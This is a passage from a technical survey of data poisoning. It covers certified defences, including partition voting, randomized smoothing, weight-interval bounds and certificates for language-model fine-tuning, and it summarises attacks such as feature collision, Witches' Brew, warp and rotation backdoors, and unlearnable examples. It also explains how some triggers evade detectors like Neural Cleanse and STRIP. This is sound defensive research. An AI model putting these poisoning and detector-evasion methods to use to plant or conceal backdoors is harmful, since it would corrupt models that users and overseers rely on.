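Their adversary inserts a false tag instead of deleting the true one. Let B be a huge set of numbers and A a random half of it. A sample too small to contain repeats looks the same whether its numbers come from A or from B, so the learner can identify the true set only from the tags. If the true set is A, the adversary adds the tag of B, and if it is B, the adversary adds the tag of some half of B that happens to contain every number in the sample. Either way, the learner sees two tags and a list of numbers consistent with both. An oblivious adversary would have to pick the half before seeing the sample, and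 the sample would soon contain numbers outside it.

Blanc and Valiant's remedy, subsampling from a larger dataset, doesn't apply here because the required dataset size grows with the number of possible examples, which is infinite for this class. Lechner and colleagues conclude that some dependence on that number is unavoidable in distribution learning. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived, and the counterexample doesn't rule out robust learning for familiar classes such as Gaussians.

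### Comparison with label-only noise

Neither kind of adversary can do everything the other can. A label-only adversary can give the learner a 6 labelled -1 when the correct label is +1, but it cannot remove any 6s because it must leave every input in place. An adversary limited to correct labels can remove all the 6s but cannot mislabel one.

In classification, false labels can raise average error more than corruption that keeps every label correct. The table gives the worst-case error of empirical risk minimization with unlimited clean data and a fixed VC dimension.

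| Alteration | Worst average error |
|---|---|
| Labels of a chosen fraction eta changed | 2 eta |
| Chosen fraction eta replaced, labels correct | eta |
| Chosen fraction eta deleted, labels correct | eta |
| Random fraction eta replaced, labels correct | 0 |
| Any number inserted, labels correct | 0 |

The target function fits all the data the learner receives, so the function the learner chooses does too. On the clean sample, the chosen function can therefore be wrong only on the original examples that the adversary removed, which are at most a fraction eta of that sample. This gives the two entries of eta.

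The ranking can reverse for learners that use the inputs for more than checking labels. L1 polynomial regression tolerates a small fraction of flipped labels, but in the earlier example a single distant input ruined the fit and would have done so with either label.

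## Certificates computed for a particular training set

The theorems so far bound a learner's error over random draws of clean data. Someone who has trained a model on one dataset may have a narrower question, such as whether an adversary could have changed a particular prediction by altering ten training examples. A certificate is a computed proof that the adversary could not have done so. The certified radius is the largest number of alterations for which the proof holds.

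*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) calls this a pointwise guarantee, rather than a distributional one about average accuracy. It needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, because it covers every dataset within the budget. But it doesn't show that the prediction is right, since a program that labels every image "cat", whatever its training data, has an unlimited radius on every prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a prediction certified stable if no permitted alteration can change it, and certified correct if it also matches the true label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are certified correct at a given budget. It allows the adversary to use the whole budget separately against each test input, so a single altered dataset may do much less damage than certified accuracy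 suggests.

A certificate also applies when the dataset was already poisoned before the learner received it, as Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip*. If no r alterations can change a prediction, undoing r alterations can't change it either, so the model gives the same answer it would have given on the clean data.

Most certificates give only a lower bound on the true radius. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact number of label flips needed to change a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. Replacing the learner with one that is easier to analyse can avoid this difficulty.

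### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi use the same kind of vote as Blum and colleagues' learner for clean-label attacks, with a separate model trained on each of k disjoint parts of the training set. One insertion or deletion therefore changes at most one vote. Suppose 30 models vote for the winning class and 14 for the runner-up. At worst, each insertion or deletion moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so eight of them produce a 22 to 22 tie. If ties go to the original winner, eight insertions or deletions cannot change the prediction. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only seven.

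Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part using only a hash, a number that a fixed rule computes from the example's content. For images, they add up the pixel values. If the assignment depended on position in the list, an adversary could insert one example at the top, shift all the others into the next part, and change every model at once. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

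When a hash of the content assigns examples to parts, an altered example counts as two changes, because the original may disappear from one part and the altered version may appear in another. A radius of eight therefore covers only four altered examples. Some alterations affect only one part, however. If the hash depends only on the sum of an image's pixels, an image rotated by a quarter turn stays in the same part and can change only one vote.

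The proof doesn't depend on how an example was altered. It assumes the worst case, in which one bad example gives the adversary full control over the vote of the model trained on it. The guarantee is therefore the same for any alteration, additive or not, including a flipped label, a rotated, warped or convolved image, or an input replaced with random numbers.

Splitting the training set into more parts raises the limit on the radius, which can't exceed k/2, but lowers accuracy because each model trains on fewer examples. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were right 50% of the time individually and 93% of the time as a group. Half of the test images were certified correct against 509 insertions or deletions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes and is much harder to learn from a few examples. With 50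 parts, the group's accuracy was 70%, and half of the test images were certified correct against nine insertions or deletions, or four altered images. With 1,000 parts, accuracy fell to 45%.

The certificates are much larger if an adversary can only flip labels. The learner can then assign examples to parts by input alone, so a flip affects only one vote, and all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on only 50 labels but is right 76% of the time, compared with 23% without the shared features. This method certified half of the test images as correct against 392 flipped labels, about a hundred times the number of altered images that the general method could tolerate.

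*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no general defence can do much better. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify a test input correctly, no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a set of N. With n = 50 and N = 60,000, this limit is about 1,200 poisoned examples. Partitioning the set into 1,200 parts of 50 examples gives a maximum radius of 600. If the conjecture holds, partitioning with the most data-efficient base learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

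### Certificates that look inside the models

The constant factor can still matter a lot, because one flipped label rarely gives an adversary control over a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute how many flips each model can withstand and combine the results. Suppose ten models vote 6 to 4, ties go to the winner, and each of the six would need 30 flipped labels to change its vote. The adversary has to change two votes, which takes 60 flips, so the radius is 59, compared with 1 from counting votes alone.

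With more than two classes, the adversary must choose which votes to switch to which class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that this is a form of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve here in time proportional to the square of the number of parts for each class. On CIFAR-10, their certificate with ten parts tolerated up to 26.5% more flips at the median than an ensemble of 1,000 parts. Heavy partitioning thus seems to have partly compensated for limited knowledge of the models.

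To find out how many flips each model can withstand, they use the neural tangent kernel. This is a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how an extremely wide neural network learns. Training such a network with squared error amounts to kernel regression, whose output on a test input is

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + ... + aₙyₙ,

where the coefficients a depend only on the inputs. With labels of -1 and +1, flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. Suppose the terms are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and -0.1, which add up to 0.7. Flipping the largest leaves 0.1, and flipping the next largest as well leaves -0.3. The exact radius is therefore one, and sorting the terms is enough to find it.

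This shortcut fails if the adversary alters inputs, because every coefficient depends nonlinearly on all the inputs. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) handles that case for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It expresses training and the attack as a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and bounds the effect of altered node features. Solving such programs can take exponential time. A related exact method for label flips could handle only a few hundred labelled examples before Mohgaonkar and colleagues sped it up. All these kernel certificates hold for sufficiently wide networks, and the kernel only approximates a network of ordinary width.

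### Votes on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partitioning to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each model in the ensemble votes on the next token. A certificate for the tenth token must also cover the first nine, because if the adversary could change any of them, the models would be continuing a different text.

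Requiring every token to stay the same is often stricter than necessary. A user whose software agent makes bank transfers cares more about the account number than the wording of the confirmation. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that nothing changes, from validity, which means that the adversary cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 60 models vote for one harmless token, 40 for another and none for the harmful one. Changing 11 votes is enough to put the second token ahead of the first, but the adversary has to change 34 votes to make the harmful token win, taking 27 from the first token and seven from the second.

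In the experiments, more than 90% of outputs were certified valid against nine changes to the training data, over stretches of more than 20 tokens. For agents that call software tools, validity was certified with up to 0.5% of the dataset modified. Stability was harder to certify, with reported stable stretches of eight tokens for preference data, which record which of two answers people like better. The ensemble also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. These guarantees concern data used after pretraining, so they don't cover poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus. Running the whole ensemble for every token is slow, and sharing most of the weights between the models reduces the delay but weakens the certificates.

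### Smoothing over random versions of the training set

Randomized smoothing trains models on different noisy versions of the data and takes their majority vote. The noise is meant to mask small alterations. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used this method to give the first pointwise certificate against data poisoning.

Suppose there are two classes and the learner flips each label at random with probability 0.4. If an adversary has already flipped one label, any particular noisy dataset becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. If 10% of the noisy datasets lead to the losing class, three adversarial flips can raise that share to at most 0.1 · 1.5³, or 34%, so the prediction cannot change. Four flips could raise it to 51%, so the guarantee no longer holds. Practical certificates get a tighter bound by using the Neyman-Pearson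 lemma to find the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote. For linear classifiers, the paper calculates the vote directly instead of training thousands of models. Its median radius on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips. Within months, partitioning more than doubled that radius.

For altered inputs, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma to every pixel of every training image. Let p be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and let z(p) be the point below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability p. If the other classes share the rest of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

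√(|d₁|² + |d₂|² + ... + |dₙ|²) < sigma · z(p),

where |dᵢ| is the Euclidean length of the change to image i. The whole training set shares this one budget. With 1,000 models, sigma = 0.5 and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.993, so the radius can't exceed 1.23. That covers about 150 images with a change of length 0.1 each, but only one image in which a single pixel goes from black to white.

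Weber and colleagues tested this on backdoor patterns of length 0.1, fine-tuning pretrained models on 0.1% of the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They certified about 24% of the test images on which the attack fooled an ordinary model. The baseline for the certificate is a training set with clean inputs but any false labels that came with the backdoor, so the certificate covers the pattern but not the mislabelling.

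Zhang and colleagues' method, BagFlip, covers changes to both inputs and labels. For each model, it draws a small random sample, or bag, of the training examples, randomly changes some of their pixels and labels, and trains on the result. For a backdoor certificate, it also adds noise to the test input. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had shown that bagging alone gives some protection. With bags of 100 and 0.5% of the examples altered, 61% of the bags contain no altered example. Once 0.69% are altered, half of the bags contain at least one, and the models' vote can no longer certify a prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the certified accuracy of plain bagging did fall to zero at just under 0.7%.

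The added noise extends this limit if each alteration is small. BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 46% on MNIST against an adversary who changes one pixel in 1% of the images. It did worse than plain bagging against arbitrary changes to the images, because the noise made the models less accurate without obscuring those changes. Its certified radius was almost zero for backdoors on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

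Certificates that count altered pixels are also weak against changes to whole images. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and a label, so a certificate against 784 altered entries doesn't cover even one completely altered example. Differential privacy bounds the influence of a whole example, regardless of its content. Its standard training method does this by limiting the length of each example's gradient and adding noise to every step. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the noise from all the training steps with noise on the test input, so that one calculation can cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger in the test input. If the test noise is Gaussian, the certificate covers only triggers with a small Euclidean length.

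### Shifted and rotated images

*Position* (2025), a critique of the use of certificates as evidence of security, describes the standard smoothing guarantee as invariance under additive perturbations. Additive perturbations are a poor way to describe moving or rotating an image. If a white vertical bar, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 white pixels turn black and 20 black pixels turn white. The Euclidean length of this change is √40, or 6.3, about five times the largest possible radius for the entire training set in Weber and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Rotating the bar by 6 degrees moves its ten outermost pixels sideways and gives a length of 4.5.

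Erasing the bar also gives a length of 4.5. A radius large enough for the small turn would therefore also cover images in which the object is missing, and no useful classifier could give the same answer for every image within that radius.

The remedy is to randomize the angle instead of the pixel values. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate or shift a test image by random amounts and state the certificate in degrees or pixels of movement. The main difficulty is that rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 30, because each rotation has to fit the result onto the pixel grid. Fischer and colleagues bound the resulting error, and *TSS* (2020) does so for combinations of rotation, scaling, brightness changes and a small Euclidean change.

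Both methods protect a finished model from altered test inputs. No one appears to have published a version for training data, though Weber and colleagues suggested this approach as future work for triggers outside their norm bounds. As a rough guide, their formula gives a shared budget of about 74 degrees for random rotations with a standard deviation of 30 degrees and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, before any allowance for grid errors. That budget would cover 100 images rotated by up to 7.4 degrees each, whereas a partition certificate limits the number of altered images but not the angle.

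### Bounds on every weight during training

Partitioning and smoothing both replace the original model with an ensemble. Sosnin and colleagues keep the model and bound the effect of an attack on its weights. At each training step, their method computes for each weight an interval containing every value it could have under any permitted alteration. If every combination of weights in the final intervals gives the same prediction, the method certifies that prediction as stable.

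The intervals tend to grow faster than the true range. Suppose a model predicts wx, w starts at zero, and ten examples all have x = 1 and y = 1. At each step, w moves halfway to the average label. If the adversary can flip one label to -1, the average is either 1 or 0.8, so w is between 0.4 and 0.5 after one step. After two steps, the true range is 0.6 to 0.75. Interval arithmetic gives 0.55 to 0.8 because it uses w = 0.4 in one part of the formula and w = 0.5 in another.

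The bounds are also looser than necessary for models with many weights, because the method assumes that the adversary can pick the worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attack has to use the same altered examples for all of them. Useful bounds therefore often require large batches or few passes through the data. Larger networks also give weaker bounds. Sosnin and colleagues' examples include a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and image models with several convolutional layers in which training changed only the last dense layers.

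The method covers deletions, arbitrary replacements, and changes of limited size to inputs and labels. Its bounds are loosest for replacements. In one experiment, a model learned to recognize an additional eye disease from retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 images. Altering about 500 images per batch by a little over 0.02 per pixel was enough to bring the certified accuracy below the model's accuracy before this training. Reaching that point with false labels alone took about 600 images per batch.

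The main advantage of Sosnin and colleagues' bounds over an ensemble is speed. For flipped labels on MNIST, they computed the bounds in seconds and put the time for an ensemble of 3,000 models at about 20 hours. But the ensemble had higher certified accuracy at every budget they tested.

Exact calculation removes the looseness but is feasible only for tiny problems. For a model with ten weights, 128 examples and one flipped label, the exact intervals had a total width of 15, compared with 340 for interval arithmetic, but took 54 minutes to compute instead of two seconds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* finds the worst attack on a whole training run, including attacks that replace examples arbitrarily. Its experiments used single-layer models and at most 320 training examples. On a synthetic dataset with 100 examples, the solver could prove within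 an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip no more than five labels. The result also holds for only one random seed and one order of the data.

### Splitting columns instead of rows

All methods that count altered examples fail if an adversary controls one column of every row, as when one of several data suppliers is compromised. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) therefore partitions the columns. Each model uses every example but only its own share of the columns, so altering one column can change only one vote.

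Suppose 20 models with five columns each vote 14 to 6, and a tie would go to the class that now has 14 votes. An adversary can then change any four columns to any values, in every training example and in the test input, without changing the prediction. The guarantee therefore covers backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning. Under entrywise corruption, the method tolerates damage to every row as long as the damage is confined to a few columns. A bad entry in a different column of each row would defeat it, as would a small rotation, which changes pixels all over the image. The guarantee also doesn't cover altered labels, because all the models share them.

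### Certifying that a prediction is right

A robustly-reliable learner gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that some function in a known class labels all clean inputs correctly. With each prediction it reports a number r, and the prediction is correct as long as the adversary altered at most r examples.

As in the counting argument for empirical risk minimization, the target makes at most r mistakes on the received data, whether the adversary replaced inputs, flipped labels, or inserted or deleted examples. If every function with at most r mistakes gives a test input the same label, that label must be correct.

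In the toy dataset with inputs from 1 to 10, suppose the learner receives the ten examples with their correct labels but doesn't know that they are clean. Any cut that labels 9 as -1 makes at least four mistakes, on 6, 7, 8 and 9. The prediction of +1 for 9 is therefore correct if the adversary altered at most three examples. The prediction for 6 is guaranteed only if the adversary altered none, since a cut at 6.5 makes only one mistake.

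Unlike a stability certificate, this guarantee fails if the assumed class contains no perfect function. It also requires a search through all functions that make few mistakes, which is hard for the same reason that empirical risk minimization is.

### Certified accuracy and training cost

The budgets in this table count different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Training times for Levine and Feizi's ensembles are the number of models multiplied by the reported time per model.

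| Method | Alteration covered | Data | Certified result | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, 2020 | Any insertion or deletion | MNIST | 50% accuracy at 509 changes | 3,000 models, 13.5 GPU-hours |
| Levine and Feizi, 2020 | Any insertion or deletion | CIFAR-10 | 50% accuracy at 9 changes | 50 models, 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Levine and Feizi, 2020 | Flipped labels | CIFAR-10 | 50% accuracy at 392 flips | 1,000 models, 5.5 GPU-hours plus feature learning |
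| Weber and colleagues, 2020 | Input changes of length 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 24% accuracy on test images that fooled an ordinary model | 1,000 models, fine-tuned on 50 images |
| Plain bagging, tested by Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Any change to an example | MNIST | 61% accuracy with 0.53% altered | 1,000 models, 16 GPU-hours |
| BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | One pixel per altered image | MNIST | 46% accuracy with 1% altered | 1,000 models, 16 GPU-hours, plus 2 hours for a lookup table |
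| Sosnin and colleagues, 2025 | Flipped labels | MNIST | Below partitioning at every tested budget | One model, seconds |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 2026 | Flipped labels | CIFAR-10 | Median radius up to 26.5% above that of 1,000 parts | 10 kernel models |
| Ghitu and Wicker, 2026 | Any insertion or deletion | Language-model training after pretraining | Over 90% of outputs valid at 9 changes | Little extra in training, but slow to run |
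| *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, 2026 | Flipped labels | 100 synthetic examples | Exact worst case up to 5 flips | One linear layer, up to an hour of solving per budget |

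## Experiments with altered training images

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will survive a certain amount of tampering. To find out how much damage tampering actually does, researchers alter training images in a specific way, train an ordinary network on them and measure its accuracy on clean test images. They usually alter far more images than any certificate covers, and sometimes all of them.

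### Random damage to every image

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, randomly corrupted every training image but kept the labels correct. They used MNIST and two datasets of the same format, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each with ten classes. One version of the corruption replaced each pixel, with probability p, by a random shade of grey. The other set each pixel to (1 - p) times its original value plus p times random noise.

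At p = 0.75, people can hardly make out what the images with replaced pixels show. A network with three hidden layers, trained on about 54,000 of these images, still correctly classified 80% to 90% of clean MNIST images and 70% to 80% of those in the other two datasets. Accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, only as p approached 1.

Networks can learn from such images because random damage averages out. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in every clean image of one class and black (0) in every clean image of another, and p is 0.97. After the damage, the pixel averages 0.515 in the first class and 0.485 in the second. This difference of 0.03 is too small to detect in a single image, where the pixel varies randomly by about 0.3. But with 5,421 images per class, the random error in each average is only 0.004, so the difference is easy to detect.

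To show that networks use these averages, Tahmassebpur and colleagues apply the neural tangent kernel, which gives each training label a coefficient, as in the certificates for flipped labels. If the training images were pure noise, they would all have the same coefficient, apart from random variation. If a little of each clean image survives, a training image's coefficient rises in proportion to its overlap with the test image. Adding up the coefficients within each class shows that the predicted class is the one whose average image, minus the overall average image, overlaps most with the test image. The network's depth and the type of noise affect only the constants.

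The theory also predicts a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to

(1 - p)² · d · N/C,

where d is the number of pixels and N/C is the number of training images per class. Halving the share of each image that survives therefore takes four times as many images to offset. In tests at p = 0.97, the measured ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to N · d, as predicted.

Random damage therefore has much the same effect whether the noise is added to the pixel or replaces it. Both versions leave a fraction 1 - p of the clean signal on average, and the rule uses only the mean and variance of the noise. In experiments with networks of 2,048 units per layer and 4,000 training images, the rule predicted accuracy well for both versions when p was above about 0.9. At lower p, the networks were more accurate than the rule predicted.

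How much accuracy survives depends on the dataset. In all three datasets, the objects are centred and the class averages alone separate the classes fairly well. Accuracy would probably fall more on photographs, since a dog can appear anywhere in the frame and in many colours. Accuracy also survives only if the noise is the same for every class. An adversary who adds a different pattern to each class shifts the class averages, and adding more images then makes the false signal clearer.

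### A few altered images with correct labels

An adversary who chooses the alterations carefully may need only one altered image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called feature collision. A network turns each image into a list of internal features, and its last layer draws a boundary between the lists of different classes. The attacker makes small changes to a picture of a dog, for example, until its features nearly match those of a target picture of a fish. People still see a dog and label it correctly. Training moves the boundary to put the altered dog on the dog side, which puts the target fish on that side too.

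In the first experiment, the learner took a network already trained by someone else and retrained only its last layer, using 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish. The attacker altered one of these pictures. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets tested, and average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. These conditions were ideal for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could easily fit a single odd example.

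A single altered image no longer worked when training adjusted every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Training changed the early layers so that the altered image's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 altered images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes this blending as critical to the success of the early attacks.

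Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how well feature collision works under different conditions. They first reproduced one of the original set-ups, with a success rate of 92%. Success fell to 51% when they added the random flips and crops that most people use in training and switched to a more common training method. It fell to 7% when they tested the network on a mirror image of the target, and was below 20% when the learner's network had a different design from the attacker's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that each network has its own features, so two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. Some of the altered images also weren't really clean-label. In one case, the attack had made a cat unrecognizable.

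Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard test in which an attacker can alter 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Against networks trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded 1.33% of the time and a newer attack, Witches' Brew, 26%. Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would, so it doesn't need the features to collide.

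*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) checks whether each training image has the same label as its nearest neighbours in feature space. An altered image of a frog fails this check if its nearest neighbours are airplanes. The check is less able to detect attacks such as MetaPoison, which don't place the altered images next to the target.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, updated September 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of Witches' Brew. Xu and colleagues again altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and tried to make a network assign each of 100 airplane pictures to each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, three times the earlier figure, but the attacker had an easier task. The network was trained for 40 passes through the data and the attacker knew its design, whereas the earlier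 test used 200 passes and averaged over three designs, two of which the attacker didn't know.

Success rates also varied widely between targets. In 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and false class, the attack worked in all eight trials, but in 17% it worked in fewer than 40% of trials. Xu and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be hard to attack by checking how consistently clean networks classified them correctly during training. For the 50 airplanes that clean networks classified correctly most consistently, the success rate was 47%, compared with 94% for the 50 they classified correctly least consistently. When the attacker could alter only 50 training images, or 0.1%, the corresponding rates for dogs were 26% and 66%.

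This pattern fits the theorem on correctly labelled replacements, in which an attacker needs fewer changes if the learner would often misclassify the target anyway. It also means that the attack is only partly responsible for the successes in easy cases. For 1,135 of 9,000 combinations across all ten classes, a clean network already predicted the false class that the attacker wanted. On TinyImageNet, however, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, consistency had no clear relation to success. Xu and colleagues suspect that their networks hadn't learned the dataset well enough for consistency to be informative.

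### Patches, warps and rotations as triggers

A backdoor attacker can also change the test image, so the altered training images only have to teach the network to recognize a trigger. The classic trigger is a patch, a small square of fixed pixels in the same corner of every altered image. The attacker falsely labels these images as the target class.

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) instead warp the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The warp is smooth and is the same for every image. With 10% of CIFAR-10 altered this way, the network classified 94% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.6% of warped ones to the target class. Nguyen and Tran also explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 warped traffic signs from 25 originals. Participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for the four other triggers in the study.

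Rotation is an even simpler transformation. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) added rotated images with false labels to datasets of traffic signs, faces and everyday objects. They tried angles from 15 to 90 degrees and altered between 0.01% and 5% of the images. The attack had a high success rate on all three datasets and left accuracy on upright images about the same. It also worked with a real stop sign that they turned by hand. In object detection, where a network finds objects in a larger scene, the attack could make the network mistake a rotated bottle for a person or miss it altogether. *BATT* (2022) similarly uses rotated and shifted images as triggers.

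Many detectors miss these triggers because they look for a small added pattern. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, examines a trained network without its training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. Getting a network to classify arbitrary pictures as airplanes normally requires a large pattern, so if a few pixels are enough, the network probably has a backdoor.

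No fixed pattern can imitate a rotation. In the earlier three-by-three grid, a pattern that imitates a quarter turn of the vertical bar has the wrong sign for a horizontal one, and the average change over both is zero. A warp behaves similarly, since it moves whatever happens to be in the picture. (Transformations cause similar trouble for certificates that limit the length of a change.)

Another detector, STRIP, blends a suspicious test image with various clean ones. A patch tends to survive the blending, so the network keeps predicting the target class, which reveals the backdoor. But blending destroys a warp, so the network's predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

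WaNet needed an extra training step to evade Neural Cleanse. A network trained only on clean images and images with the chosen warp learned to recognize pixel-level traces of the warping. Neural Cleanse could approximate those traces with a sparse scatter of dots, and it flagged the network. Nguyen and Tran avoided detection by also training on images with random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp triggered the backdoor. They assume an attacker who runs the entire training process and then hands over the model, so their success against detectors is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by tampering only with data.

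The rotation attack requires control of only the data. Wu and colleagues found that none of the defenses they tested, which were Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two methods that filter the training set, consistently stopped it. They also trained on randomly rotated copies of the images. This protected against trigger angles within the range of the random rotations, but not outside it, where it sometimes made the attack stronger. Covering every angle would reduce accuracy on clean images, because some classes, such as the digits 6 and 9, are distinguished by their orientation.

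Newer detectors don't assume that a trigger is a small added pattern. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) searches the network's features instead of the image's pixels. Whatever a trigger does to the image, the network has to convert it into features that lead to the target class, so the method looks for an input transformation that produces such features.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) searches through families of triggers, including patches, blended patterns and warps. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that DeBackdoor detects backdoors almost perfectly using a set of clean images less than 1% the size of the training set. But someone has to describe each family in advance. Rotation isn't among the four examples in *DeBackdoor*, though the method could presumably include it.

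A third approach relies on networks' tendency to overfit to a trigger, whatever its form. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that this signal can be too weak to notice if only a few training images contain the trigger. It steers the search away from the features that images of the class normally have, so that the trigger's contribution is easier to detect.

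According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, detectors that reconstruct the trigger need it to be consistent and to have a small effect in feature space. They can also perform poorly if several triggers lead to the same class.

Clean-label triggers, which the attacker places only in images that already belong to the target class, are particularly hard to trace. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that no detector it tested, including its own, reliably identified the target class of such an attack. One adjustment recovered the target class, but the detector then failed on ordinary backdoors and rated clean networks as more suspicious than tampered ones. Clean-label triggers are also harder for the attacker to use because, as *Checkerboard* (2026) notes, a fixed pattern has to compete with the genuine features of the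 class, which predict the same label.

There may be a limit in principle to how well backdoors can be detected. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard. The attacker in that paper hides the backdoor directly in the model's weights, so the proof doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by altering training images.

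### Altering every image to make the data useless

Someone who posts photographs online may alter every picture before publishing it to try to stop companies from training on the photographs without permission. The person publishing the images is then the attacker in the technical sense, and the company is looking for a defence.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add faint noise to each training image, chosen to make the network's training loss as small as possible. Training works by reducing the loss, and a network that can predict the label from the noise has little loss left to reduce by learning what the pictures show. It therefore performs poorly on clean images, which lack the noise.

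The most successful early countermeasure was adversarial training, originally meant for evasion attacks. At each step, it replaces every training image with the version on which the network performs worst, among all those within a certain distance of the original. This set is called a norm ball, and in the experiments below it contains all images that differ from the original by at most 4 brightness levels in any pixel.

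Suppose the noise brightens every cat picture by 2 levels and darkens every dog picture by 2. A network trained normally can tell the two classes apart by this shift alone. Adversarial training can darken the cats by 4 levels and brighten the dogs by 4, which gives each class the other's original shift. The network can then no longer rely on the shift and has to learn the shapes of the animals, which a change of 4 levels can't hide.

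Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, responded with noise that keeps the loss small even during adversarial training. The noise works only against the perturbation limit it was designed for. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 data with this noise reached 48% accuracy with a limit of 4 pixel levels and 79% with a limit of 8.

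Sadasivan and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the use of small additive noise and propose a blur instead. Each class gets its own filter, which recomputes every pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels around it (a convolution). For example, a row of pixels crossing a thin white line on a black background has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The filter for one class might smear light to both sides, giving 0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, while the filter for another smears it only to the right, giving 0, 0, 1, 0.3, 0. Neither filter changes an evenly white area once the values are rescaled to fit the permitted range.

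A change of 4 brightness levels is only 0.016 on this scale, so adversarial training can't turn one smear into the other. A limit large enough to allow that would also let it erase many of the real edges that the network needs to learn. Subtracting a single pattern wouldn't work either, because the blur depends on the picture. A filter multiplies each spatial-frequency component of the image by a factor, whereas noise adds to it.

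The table gives the accuracy on clean test images that Sadasivan and colleagues report for a ResNet-18, a standard network, trained on only altered images. ImageNet-100 consists of larger photographs in 100 classes, and the limit for adversarial training is 4 levels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet-100, ordinary training | ImageNet-100, adversarial training |
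|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | 89.5% | 80.7% | 66.6% |
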